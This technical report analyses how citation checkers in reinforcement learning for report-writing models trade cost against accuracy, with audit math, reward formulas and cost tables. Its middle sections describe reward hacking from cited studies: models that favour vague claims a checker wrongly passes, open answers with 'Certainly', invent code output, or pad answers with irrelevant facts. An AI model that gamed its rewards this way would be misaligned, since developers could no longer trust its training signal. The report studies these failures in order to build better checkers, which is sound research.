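A cheaper safeguard is to recheck a random sample of the claims that the cheap checker accepted. Suppose it confidently accepts 5,000 claims per training step and the developer has Astra recheck 1% of them against the whole page. Each recheck costs about $0.10, so the audit costs $5 per step and $20,000 over the run. If 8% of the acceptances are wrong, an estimate from one step's 50 audited claims has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to judge that step. After 20 steps the developer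 has 1,000 audited claims and a margin of 1.7 points, enough to notice if the error rate doubles.

The audit sample has to include the most confident acceptances, since no other part of the cascade examines them. An audit corrects only the claims it rechecks, so the verdicts on the other 99% don't change. It is useful because the developer can use the results to decide when to raise the threshold or retrain the checker.

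A language model is an unreliable auditor because it often repeats the cheap checker's mistakes. Jev accepted 289 of the 495 claims, 46 of them wrongly. An audit by Astra would have rejected 59 of the 289, but only 22 of those were real errors, and it would have missed the other 24. The estimated error rate among accepted claims would therefore have been 20%, when the true rate was 16%.

A language model may be most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev is most confident, which is also where an audit is needed most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied cascades that score work against rubrics. Shared errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, where 80.5% to 92.8% of errors were repeats, depending on the test set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that, in rubric judging, about 96% of language models' verdicts on Jev's most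 confident mistakes repeated the wrong answer. The overlap may be smaller for claims with a cited page, since the judge can check them against definite text, but neither source tested that.

People therefore need to review the audited claims on which the two models disagree, to find out which is right, and a random sample of those on which they agree, because errors that both models make appear only there. This review finds unsupported claims in the report writer's own work, which are the kind of hard examples that the threshold calculation needs. The program should combine them with unsupported claims from the escalated group, and give each audited claim more weight. If the audit covers 1% of acceptances, each error it finds represents about 100.

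## Which checking errors distort what the writer learns

An audit can show how often a checker is wrong, but not how much its errors harm training. Some researchers conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough because its mistakes average out over many reports. Others find that a model in training learns to exploit a checker's weak points. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that most of this conflict comes from studying different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it.

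### Errors that only slow learning

Suppose the cited pages support a share *p* of a report's claims. The checker wrongly accepts a share *a* of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a share *b* of the supported ones. It therefore accepts p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a of all claims, which simplifies to:

expected reward = a + p(1 − a − b)

Group-relative training compares reports on the same question. For two reports with supported shares p₁ and p₂:

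difference in expected reward = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

The constant *a* cancels. A lenient checker raises every report's score, but training subtracts the group average, so the extra reward has no effect. The true difference remains, multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*.

The table compares a report with 27 supported claims out of 36 and one with 24. The false acceptance rates of 0.14 and 0.23 are close to those Do Rosario and Atef measured for GPT-6 Astra and Jev, and the false rejection rate of 0.20 is an assumption.

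| a | b | 1 − a − b | Reward, 27 of 36 supported | Reward, 24 of 36 supported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.055 |
| 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.658 | 0.610 | 0.048 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo this shrinkage if the errors didn't also add noise. By chance, the checker makes more mistakes on some reports than on others. If the errors are independent, the better report scores higher about 73% of the time with the checker in the second row and 69% with the one in the third, counting ties as half. Training still moves in the right direction on average, but it needs more comparisons.

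Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the corresponding result for tasks in which each attempt is either right or wrong. The average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if 1 − a − b is positive, drifts if it is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and flipped some of its rewards at random, the direction of learning changed at 1 − a − b = 0, as predicted.

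The formula also helps in choosing between Astra and Jev. Their false rejection rates in the same test were 27% and 18%, so 1 − a − b is 0.593 for Astra and 0.586 for Jev. If their errors were uniform, the two judges would train a report writer about equally well, despite the large difference in price. Under that assumption, in a report with 27 supported and 9 unsupported claims, each false acceptance does three times as much harm as each false rejection, because there are a third as many unsupported claims. Astra becomes the better judge when this factor exceeds 2.8, so it is slightly better here.

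Other experiments support the view that random errors do limited damage, at least in programming tasks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered a model's peak unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. But a training run has a fixed length, so slower learning can produce a worse final model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With 1 − a − b at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Tolerance for errors also varies by model. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

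### Errors that a writer can exploit

The constant cancels only if the checker makes the same errors on every kind of claim. If the rates differ, the expected reward is a sum over kinds:

expected reward = Σ (share of claims of kind k) × [aₖ + pₖ(1 − aₖ − bₖ)]

A report writer chooses what kinds of claims to make, so it can raise its reward by making more of the kinds the checker wrongly passes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

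Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported precise claims but 60% of unsupported vague ones, and wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims of each kind. Suppose also that the writer's sources support 75% of its precise claims and 50% of its vague ones.

| Precise claims | Vague claims | Claims supported | False acceptance rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 27 (75%) | 10% | 0.70 |
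| 16 | 20 | 22 (61%) | 46% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 36 | 18 (50%) | 60% | 0.75 |

The reward rises as the reports get worse. If one claim in 20 is vague when training begins, an audit finds a false acceptance rate of about 15%, similar to Astra's. The rate then climbs as the writer changes, even though the checker stays the same.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this effect in a controlled experiment. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added errors to the checker. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's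 output. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect checker.

Answers with "Certainly" usually contained sound arithmetic, while answers with "python" were worse than average. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on the quality of the answers containing the phrase and on how often the model used the phrase before training. Report writers already produce some vague sentences, so training can amplify them from the start.

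The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted wrong answers only when they erred in one particular direction. The second version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to a worse model, because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

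False rejections did much less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Switching languages doesn't change the answer to a sum, but a report writer that avoids a rejected kind of claim may leave out something the reader needs.

Models can also exploit flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model served as the judge and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In work by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

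*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a counterexample. It trained models to write programs, using tests that passed some wrong programs, and the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow. Close to half of this misplaced reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. A programming model can't choose its tasks, which may explain why it couldn't exploit the tests' errors. A report writer has more freedom because it chooses its own claims.

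A developer can test for some of these problems in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a judge and observes what happens in training. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening judges before training to predict which flaws models will exploit.

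### What cheaper checking might teach

Each way of reducing the compute needed for the check concentrates errors on particular claims. The effects described here are predictions from the formula and from experiments on other tasks, not results from training report writers.

Retrieval will probably discourage claims that combine evidence from several sentences. Suppose it finds each necessary sentence 95% of the time, independently, and the checker accepts 90% of supported claims when it has all the evidence. The checker then passes 86% of supported claims that depend on one sentence but only 77% of those that depend on three. If pages support 75% of both kinds, replacing 12 of a report's 36 claims with simpler ones raises its expected reward by about 0.02. That is less than the effect of one wrong verdict, but it favors simpler claims every time. The writer may learn to list Harwick's output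 and number of turbines without comparing them across years. Even a perfect checker would encourage this if the writer made more mistakes in comparisons, and retrieval would strengthen the incentive.

Accepting a claim if any passage supports it will probably favor vague claims. "The plant performed well in recent years" loosely matches many passages, so it is more likely than a precise claim to be wrongly accepted on at least one of them. If the judge wrongly accepts precise claims 1% of the time and vague ones 5% of the time on each passage, checking five passages raises those rates to 5% and 23%. A judge that sees all the passages together may also accept vague claims too easily.

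A judge may pass more unsupported claims toward the end of a long batch. If the batch follows the order of the report, the writer could learn to put its weakest claims near the end. A program can prevent this by shuffling the claims before each call, so that a claim's chance of passing no longer depends on its place in the report. The direction of the error is also uncertain, since one of Trivedy and colleagues' judges became more lenient and another stricter when judging whole rubrics at once.

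A small trained checker that rejects too many good claims about tables may teach the writer to avoid tables, while one that accepts too many bad claims may teach it to stop reading tables carefully. Developers therefore need both error rates for each kind of claim.

Leung and colleagues similarly predict, also without training a model, that writers will exploit a lenient judge and will hedge too much or cite too little under a strict one. Since their judges caught most planted errors but rejected many good citations, they recommend concentrating on the problem of excessive strictness. That advice fits their test set, but a trained writer won't necessarily make the errors that researchers planted. It will tend toward whichever errors the judge misses, even if those are rare at first.

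### Training with weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on real judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge that scored its answers against rubrics was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers, but its scores were not used in training.

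Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, compared with 92% for the strong judge in both subjects. During training, the weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

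| Training judge | Medical: wrongly credited share of new credits | Science: wrongly credited share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

This measure can exaggerate exploitation. Once a model stops improving, few new credits are deserved, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. But the model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so a developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop.

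The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted an answer that matched the general topic but not the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions. A citation checker could make the same mistakes by passing a sentence when the page supports only half of it, or when the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Splitting sentences into atomic claims should help with the partly supported ones.

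These results are good evidence that a judge's weaknesses can distort training, and that a better judge reduces the problem. They are weaker evidence about how accurate a citation checker has to be, because a cited page gives the checker a definite text to compare with, which a rubric often doesn't, and because the researchers ran each setup only once.

An experiment with a different judge in DR Tulu seems to suggest the opposite. In the main run, GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers and citations, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B in both roles. They had built DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B, so the judge was no stronger than the model the writer started from.

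| | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 models | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

The reported average score rose 5.7 points with the GPT models as judges and 4.4 with the weaker judge, Qwen3-8B. The four scores in the first row average 54.5, though, which would make the gains 5.1 and 3.9. Most of the improvement came from ScholarQA, a test of scientific literature reviews that includes citation quality. On the other three tests, the average gain was 2.3 points with the GPT models and only 0.8 with Qwen3-8B.

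The experiment shows that a developer can improve a report writer without a strong proprietary judge. It doesn't show that errors in checking citations are harmless, because replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B also changed how the rubrics were written. Qwen3-8B wrote them from the final answers alone, while GPT-4.1 was also given the searches behind each answer. The rubrics also changed during training, so they could penalize bad habits as they appeared, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. The citation reward was on for only part of the run and may have had little influence, since the results were similar when Shao and colleagues continued one run with and without it. To isolate the effect of checking errors, they would have to keep the rubrics and their judge fixed and change only the citation checker.

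### Problems that an accurate checker cannot fix

A writer can also raise its score without deceiving the checker, by making fewer claims. If the score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, then a report with a single supported claim scores perfectly, and one correct claim is easier to write than 50. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who made VeriScore fast enough for training, found that rewarding only factual precision encouraged shorter and less detailed answers.

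A writer can avoid this by adding facts that are true but irrelevant. In one early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A perfect checker would accept nearly all of the reply.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues responded with a reward in three parts. For an answer with *T* claims, of which the evidence supports *F*:

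reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also penalizes very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 and an answer with 50 scores 0.98. The second part rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further fact worth less than the one before. With λ at 0.01, doubling the supported facts from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.01. The third part depends on whether a language model judges the answer better overall than one from the model before training. With μ at 0.1, winning that comparison is worth about ten percentage points of precision.

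They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the original model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
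| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision and the worst win rate, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. Adding the comparison with a reference answer raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision slightly. The results are less clear about short answers, because rewarding precision alone reduced the total number of claims from about 46 to 40 but increased the number of supported claims. The paper's main model was trained with λ set to zero, so its reward used only two of the three parts.

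A reward for overall quality also has weaknesses. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate, probably because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including content and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A citation reward would penalize some of the added errors, and a relevance reward would discourage padding a report with well-cited trivia.

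## How much of a training run to spend on checking

The cost example assumes that a program checks every cited claim in every report at all 4,000 training steps. A developer can also save money and time by checking less often, but researchers differ on how much checking a run needs. DR Tulu's training run, the source of the example's step and report counts, used a citation reward for only about a third of its steps. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) included a citation reward with a fixed weight but trained on far fewer reports.

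### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

DR Tulu marks each cited statement with the ID of one or more snippets, the pieces of text that its search tools returned. Shao and colleagues keep these snippets in a store. For each cited claim, the judge rates how well the snippets support it (*r* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none) and whether they are relevant to it (*p* is 1 or 0). For an uncited claim, the judge decides only whether it needs a citation. If it does, *r* is 0, and otherwise 1, while *p* is always 1. The program then calculates:

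claim score = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that exist in the store

Suppose a report has 36 cited claims. The snippets fully support 24, partly support 6 and don't support the other 6. The report also has 4 uncited claims that need a citation. The partly supported claims score 0.67 each, so the average over all 40 claims is 0.70. If every ID is real, the reward is 0.82. A report with real IDs and no supported claims would still get 0.40, but this 0.40 cancels out when every report in a group cites only real snippets.

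Asking the judge whether a snippet is relevant to a claim is almost redundant. An unsupported claim scores 0 regardless of relevance, and a snippet that supports at least part of a claim must be relevant to it, so the relevance answer can change the score only if it contradicts the judge's answer about support. Asking for it doubles the calls for cited claims. With 36 cited claims per report, a step of 256 reports takes 18,432 calls, plus one for each uncited claim.

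### Switching the reward off and on again

The full run took 70 days, at roughly 25 minutes per step, and used about 27,000 GPU hours. More hardware didn't speed it up, because outside services limited the rate of requests during rollouts. The citation reward had converged and was slowing training, so Shao and colleagues turned it off at step 650 and restored it at step 3,350, when citation quality had dropped. At 18,432 calls per step, the 2,700 steps without it saved about 50 million calls.

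Figures from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the citation reward slowed training. By their figures, DR Tulu had used about 6,000 GPU hours by step 1,000 and 9,700 by step 1,900. The 900 steps between, all without the citation reward, therefore took about 4.1 GPU hours each. If steps 650 to 1,000 ran at the same rate, the first 650 took about 7.0 each, or 70% more. This estimate is shaky because the last 2,100 steps averaged 8.2 GPU hours each even though most had no citation reward, so something else must have slowed them.

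Shao and colleagues tested whether the reward was still useful by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 twice, once with the reward and once without it.

| Citation reward | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Off | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The run without the reward did slightly better on average, but citation quality later fell so far that the researchers restored the reward. Both findings can be true because citations make up only an eighth of the average. Only one of the four scores, ScholarQA, includes them, and it is the mean of rubric coverage, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. If citation precision and recall both fell by 5 points, the average would drop by only about 0.6, the same as the difference between the two runs.

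DR Tulu's detailed ScholarQA results suggest that gains elsewhere can also hide a decline in citations. The figures for steps 1,000 and 1,900 come from Zhu and colleagues, whose overall score for step 1,000 is slightly higher than the 85.8 that Shao and colleagues report.

| Step | Rubric coverage | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall | ScholarQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
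| 0 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| 1,000 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| 1,900 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| 4,000 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the reward off, both citation measures fell by about 2 points. Rubric coverage rose by nearly 5, so the overall score hardly moved. The test has only 100 questions, so a drop of 2 points could be chance, but it fits what the researchers noticed later. By step 4,000, precision had recovered but recall had not. These scores don't show whether the restored reward raised recall or only stopped it from falling further.

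The test also ran for only 650 steps without the reward, compared with 2,700 in the main run, and a habit that the model learned early may fade slowly. The result is fairly good evidence that a developer can pause a citation reward for several hundred steps, but weak evidence that a run can do without one.

A developer who pauses the reward can watch for a decline at little cost. Suppose the model answers the same 50 questions every 50 steps, and GPT-6 Astra checks all 1,800 claims in the answers against whole pages. That adds an average of 36 checks per training step, 0.4% of the number in the cost example, and costs about $14,400 over the run. A drop of four or five points would probably be noticeable, and the developer could then resume the reward.

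### Snippets instead of pages

DR Tulu's judge reads only what the writer's tools returned, mostly search extracts and paragraphs from papers. The writer can also open web pages, but the program truncates them during training. Zhu and colleagues cap each tool result at 4,096 tokens.

Assuming the cited text averages 200 tokens, the 9,216 checks in one step of the cost example would require 1.8 million input tokens, a fiftieth of the 92 million for whole pages. With GPT-6 Astra, that would cost $18 per step and $74,000 over the run. But the question, claim and instructions may together be as long as the cited text, which would double the cost.

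With snippets, the program also doesn't have to fetch pages again, so dead links and paywalls don't affect the reward. It can catch an invented ID without a language model, and the judge and the writer get the same text.

However, a snippet may stop just before a qualification, such as the note that Harwick's figure of 12,000 homes assumes every turbine is running. If the report also omits that condition, the judge will accept the claim. A retrieval step in the checker might find the condition because it uses the claim to search the page, whereas the search engine chose the snippet before the claim was written.

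The same claim would fail a good whole-page check, which would give the writer an incentive to open pages and read further. Checking against snippets gives the writer full credit for relying on a search extract. A judge that sees only snippets can also reject a claim that the page supports elsewhere, but that does less harm in training, because a writer that never saw the supporting text was guessing.

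DR Tulu's high citation scores on ScholarQA don't rule out this problem, because that test also judges the citations against DR Tulu's snippets. One remedy is to store more of the page when the writer retrieves a snippet. With 1,000 tokens around each snippet, the judge would read about 9 million tokens per step, a tenth of what it would read with whole pages.

### The same reward with an open judge

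Zhu and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's reward and used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to judge both citations and rubrics. They told the model to rate a claim as fully supported if the snippet supports "most information" in it, and as partly supported if a small portion is missing or contradicted. These instructions are lenient, since a sentence with the right plant and year but the wrong output could still score 0.67.

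They also changed the part of the reward that needs no judge, which now depends on the share of real IDs and the share of cited passages that are long enough to mean something. Reports get a little more for spreading citations through the text and for citing up to six different snippets. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total, and 60% of that comes from the judge's verdicts, so they determine only 12% of a report's reward.

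Training took 140 steps with 512 reports each. Citation precision rose from 83.9 to 89.3 after 75 steps and to 91.5 after 140, while recall rose from 61.4 to 72.1 and then stayed level. As with DR Tulu, much of the improvement came early.

The run produced 71,680 reports. With 36 cited claims per report and two calls per claim, that is about 5 million calls, compared with 24 million for the 1,300 steps in which DR Tulu had its citation reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the short run mainly to better rubrics, which they built by collecting evidence before writing the questions. Training on fewer reports reduces the number of calls without making any check less thorough.

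### One extraction for several rewards

A report's claims have to be extracted before a judge can check them, and a developer with several rewards may end up running that extraction more than once. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained models for legal, tax and news work with separate rewards for factuality and relevance. For each paragraph, a single call picks out the text that makes claims, rewords it to make sense alone, and splits it into atomic claims. Both rewards use the resulting list, so a report with 12 paragraphs takes 12 calls. It would take 72 if each reward ran its own extraction and each of the three tasks needed its own call. The drawback is that if the extraction misses a claim, neither reward checks it.

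The factuality judge reads the cited documents, not only snippets. If a paragraph has no citations, the program marks its claims as uncited without calling the judge. The judge checks other claims in batches, reading the documents cited in the same paragraph one chunk at a time until it reaches a verdict.

Suppose a document has 10 chunks and the evidence for a supported claim is equally likely to be in any of them. If the judge stops when it finds the evidence, it reads 5.5 chunks on average for a supported claim and all 10 for an unsupported one. With 75% of claims supported, the average is 6.6 chunks, about a third less than reading the whole document. The saving grows as the writer improves, because more of its claims are supported. Batching reduces the saving, because the judge has to keep reading until every claim in the batch is settled. Stopping early can also miss a qualification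 in a later chunk.

The reward is the average of these scores:

| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Supported by the cited documents | 1 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No citation or no support found | 0.1 |
| Cited documents irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicted | 0 |

A second judging step gives full marks to an uncited or irrelevant claim that follows from claims that have already passed. Chen, Parker and colleagues used the factuality and citation rewards only for the smaller of their two models, and in the first stage of reinforcement learning they used them only for report-writing tasks.

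### Checking a sample of claims

The program could also check a random sample of each report's claims. If it checks *n* of *N* claims and the pages support a share *s* of them, the standard error of the estimated share is:

standard error = √[ s(1 − s)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

With 10 of 36 claims checked and 80% of them supported, the standard error is √(0.016 × 26/35), or about 11 percentage points. The reports in a group may differ by less than that. The table's last column compares a report with 27 supported claims to one with 24, a difference of 8 points. The comparison assumes a perfect checker and counts ties as half.

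| Claims checked per report | Checks per step | Standard error at 80% support | Chance that the better report scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,280 | 17 points | 62% |
| 10 | 2,560 | 11 points | 68% |
| 18 | 4,608 | 7 points | 78% |
| 24 | 6,144 | 5 points | 86% |
| 36 | 9,216 | 0 | 100% |

A judge with a false acceptance rate of 23% and a false rejection rate of 20% ranked these two reports correctly 69% of the time when it checked all 36 claims. A perfect check of 10 claims does about as well. Sampling 10 claims makes an expensive judge 3.6 times cheaper, while replacing GPT-6 Astra with the decision model Jev makes whole-page checks in the cost example about 240 times cheaper. On price alone, checking every claim with a cheap checker is the better choice. The advantage of sampling is that its errors are random, so the writer can't learn to exploit them, provided the program chooses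 the sample after the writer has finished the report.

How much sampling slows training depends on the weight of the citation reward. Suppose the true share of supported claims has a standard deviation of 8 points within a group, and this share is the whole reward. Sampling 10 claims adds noise of about 10.9 points, so nearly two-thirds of the variance in rewards is noise. Training would need about 2.9 times as many reports to make the same progress ((8² + 10.9²)/8²), and would save only a fifth of the checks compared with checking every claim.

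Chen, Parker and colleagues use a similar comparison to screen judges. They have a judge score the same reports several times, then divide the variation between reports by the variation between repeated scores of the same report. A ratio near 1 means signal and noise are about equal. They found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. In the sampling example, even a perfectly consistent judge would have a ratio of only 0.73 (8/10.9), because each score would come from a different sample of claims.

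Sampling works much better when citations are a small part of the reward. Under Zhu and colleagues' weights, the verdicts count for 12% of the reward, so sampling noise of 11 points in the share of supported claims adds only 1.3 points of noise to the total. Rubric scores count for 50%, so if their standard deviation is 10 points, they contribute 5 points. Sampling then raises the variance of the total reward by about 7%. About 7% more reports would make up for this, and the program would still do 72% fewer checks per report.

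When claims are batched so that the judge reads each page only once, sampling whole pages requires less reading than sampling individual claims. Ten random claims fall on about 7.6 of a report's 12 source pages, so the judge still reads nearly two-thirds of the text. Choosing 4 pages at random and checking all 12 of their claims reduces that to a third. The estimate from whole pages will be less accurate, though, if a writer tends to get several claims from the same page wrong.

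### Checking some steps or some questions

Another way to save calls is to check every claim, but only at every fourth step. The verdicts stay just as reliable, but at the steps in between, nothing stops the other rewards from encouraging bad citations. Short gaps should do less harm than DR Tulu's gap of 2,700 steps, though none of these experiments tested them.

Checking a quarter of the questions at each step spreads the checks more evenly. In the cost example, that means checking all eight reports for 8 of the 32 questions, or 2,304 checks per step. The comparison stays fair because group-relative training only compares reports on the same question. Checking only two of the eight reports on a question would be unfair, since those two would have a reward that the others lacked. Spreading the checks also makes it easier to stay below a provider's request limit.

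### Reusing pages and overlapping the work

Chen, Parker and colleagues keep cited documents in a local cache and call outside services only for documents missing from it. In a long run, this can avoid most fetches. DR Tulu went through its training questions 14.5 times and wrote eight reports per question each time, or about 116 per question in total. At 12 pages per report, that would mean 1,392 fetches per question without a cache. If those reports cited only 100 different pages between them, a cache would avoid 93% of the fetches. It would also ensure that the judge checked every report against the same version of each page.

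Caching verdicts saves less, because two reports rarely make a claim in the same words. It works better in mathematics, where answers repeat. *JURY-RL* (2026) checks mathematical answers with formal proofs. Early in training, each step took about 100 seconds for training and 200 seconds for verification. As the cache filled, the time per step approached that of training with known answers.

The program can also avoid much of the wait by checking finished reports while the model is still writing others. *FALCA* (2026) scores the work of search agents in this way, and *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) computes rewards asynchronously to reduce idle time. In the cost example, the 9,216 calls take nearly 8 minutes if they all start after the last report. If the reports finish at an even rate over 25 minutes, the checker can keep up and has only 36 calls left after the last report. These take about 5 seconds,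 similar to the time per response that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues achieved with parallel calls.

Thomson's training goes further and overlaps writing, judging and updating the model, so a report may come from a model up to five versions old. But overlap doesn't reduce the number of calls or raise a provider's limit. DR Tulu's training already overlapped writing with model updates, and the citation reward still slowed it. *Iris* (2026) avoids outside services by running a large open judge inside the training cluster, but that judge only compares a final answer with a reference. A citation reward would need dozens of verdicts per report.

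### What share of a run goes to checking

Other training runs in 2026 spent very different shares of their time on rewards. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a learned reward model that scored whole responses added only 8% to the time per step. *JURY-RL* reports 180 seconds for a step with a language model as judge. If the rest of the step again took 100 seconds, the judge took about 44% of the total.

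*DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a model to verify claims by asking questions about them, and its judge took up far more of the run. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, training used two GPUs for 120 hours, or 240 GPU hours. With eight small judges of 400 million parameters each, it used one GPU for 48 hours. The large judge therefore accounted for at least 80% of the original compute, including the time the other GPU spent waiting for it. Switching to the small judges lowered average accuracy only from 86.3% to 85.8% on the main tests and by about a point on two others. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU hours, but this has to be done only once.

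*Features as Rewards* (2026) spent 12.43 hours collecting rewards over 300 steps on 128 GPUs, which cost about $3,800 at its price of $2.40 per GPU hour. The paper compares this with a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge that searches the web, at $35 per thousand searches. At that rate, one search for each of the 9,216 claims in the cost example would cost $323 per step. Checking against a page or snippet that the writer has already cited avoids that expense.

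At $2.40 per GPU hour, DR Tulu's 27,000 GPU hours would cost about $65,000. The table adds the cost of checking from the example and shows checking's share of the total. It leaves out the cost of searches, rubrics and, for the general models, output tokens.

| Checker and method | Cost for all 4,000 steps | Share of total | Cost for 1,300 steps | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, whole pages | $3.69 million | 98% | $1.20 million | 95% |
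| GPT-6 Astra, two passages | $737,000 | 92% | $240,000 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whole pages | $111,000 | 63% | $36,000 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whole pages, three claims per call | $37,000 | 36% | $12,000 | 16% |
| Jev, whole pages | $15,500 | 19% | $5,000 | 7% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters, whole pages | $8,900 | 12% | $2,900 | 4% |

Checking with GPT-6 Astra costs more than the rest of the training, even on DR Tulu's reduced schedule. That schedule saves only about $6,000 if MiniCheck does the checking, so a developer would have little financial reason to switch the reward off.
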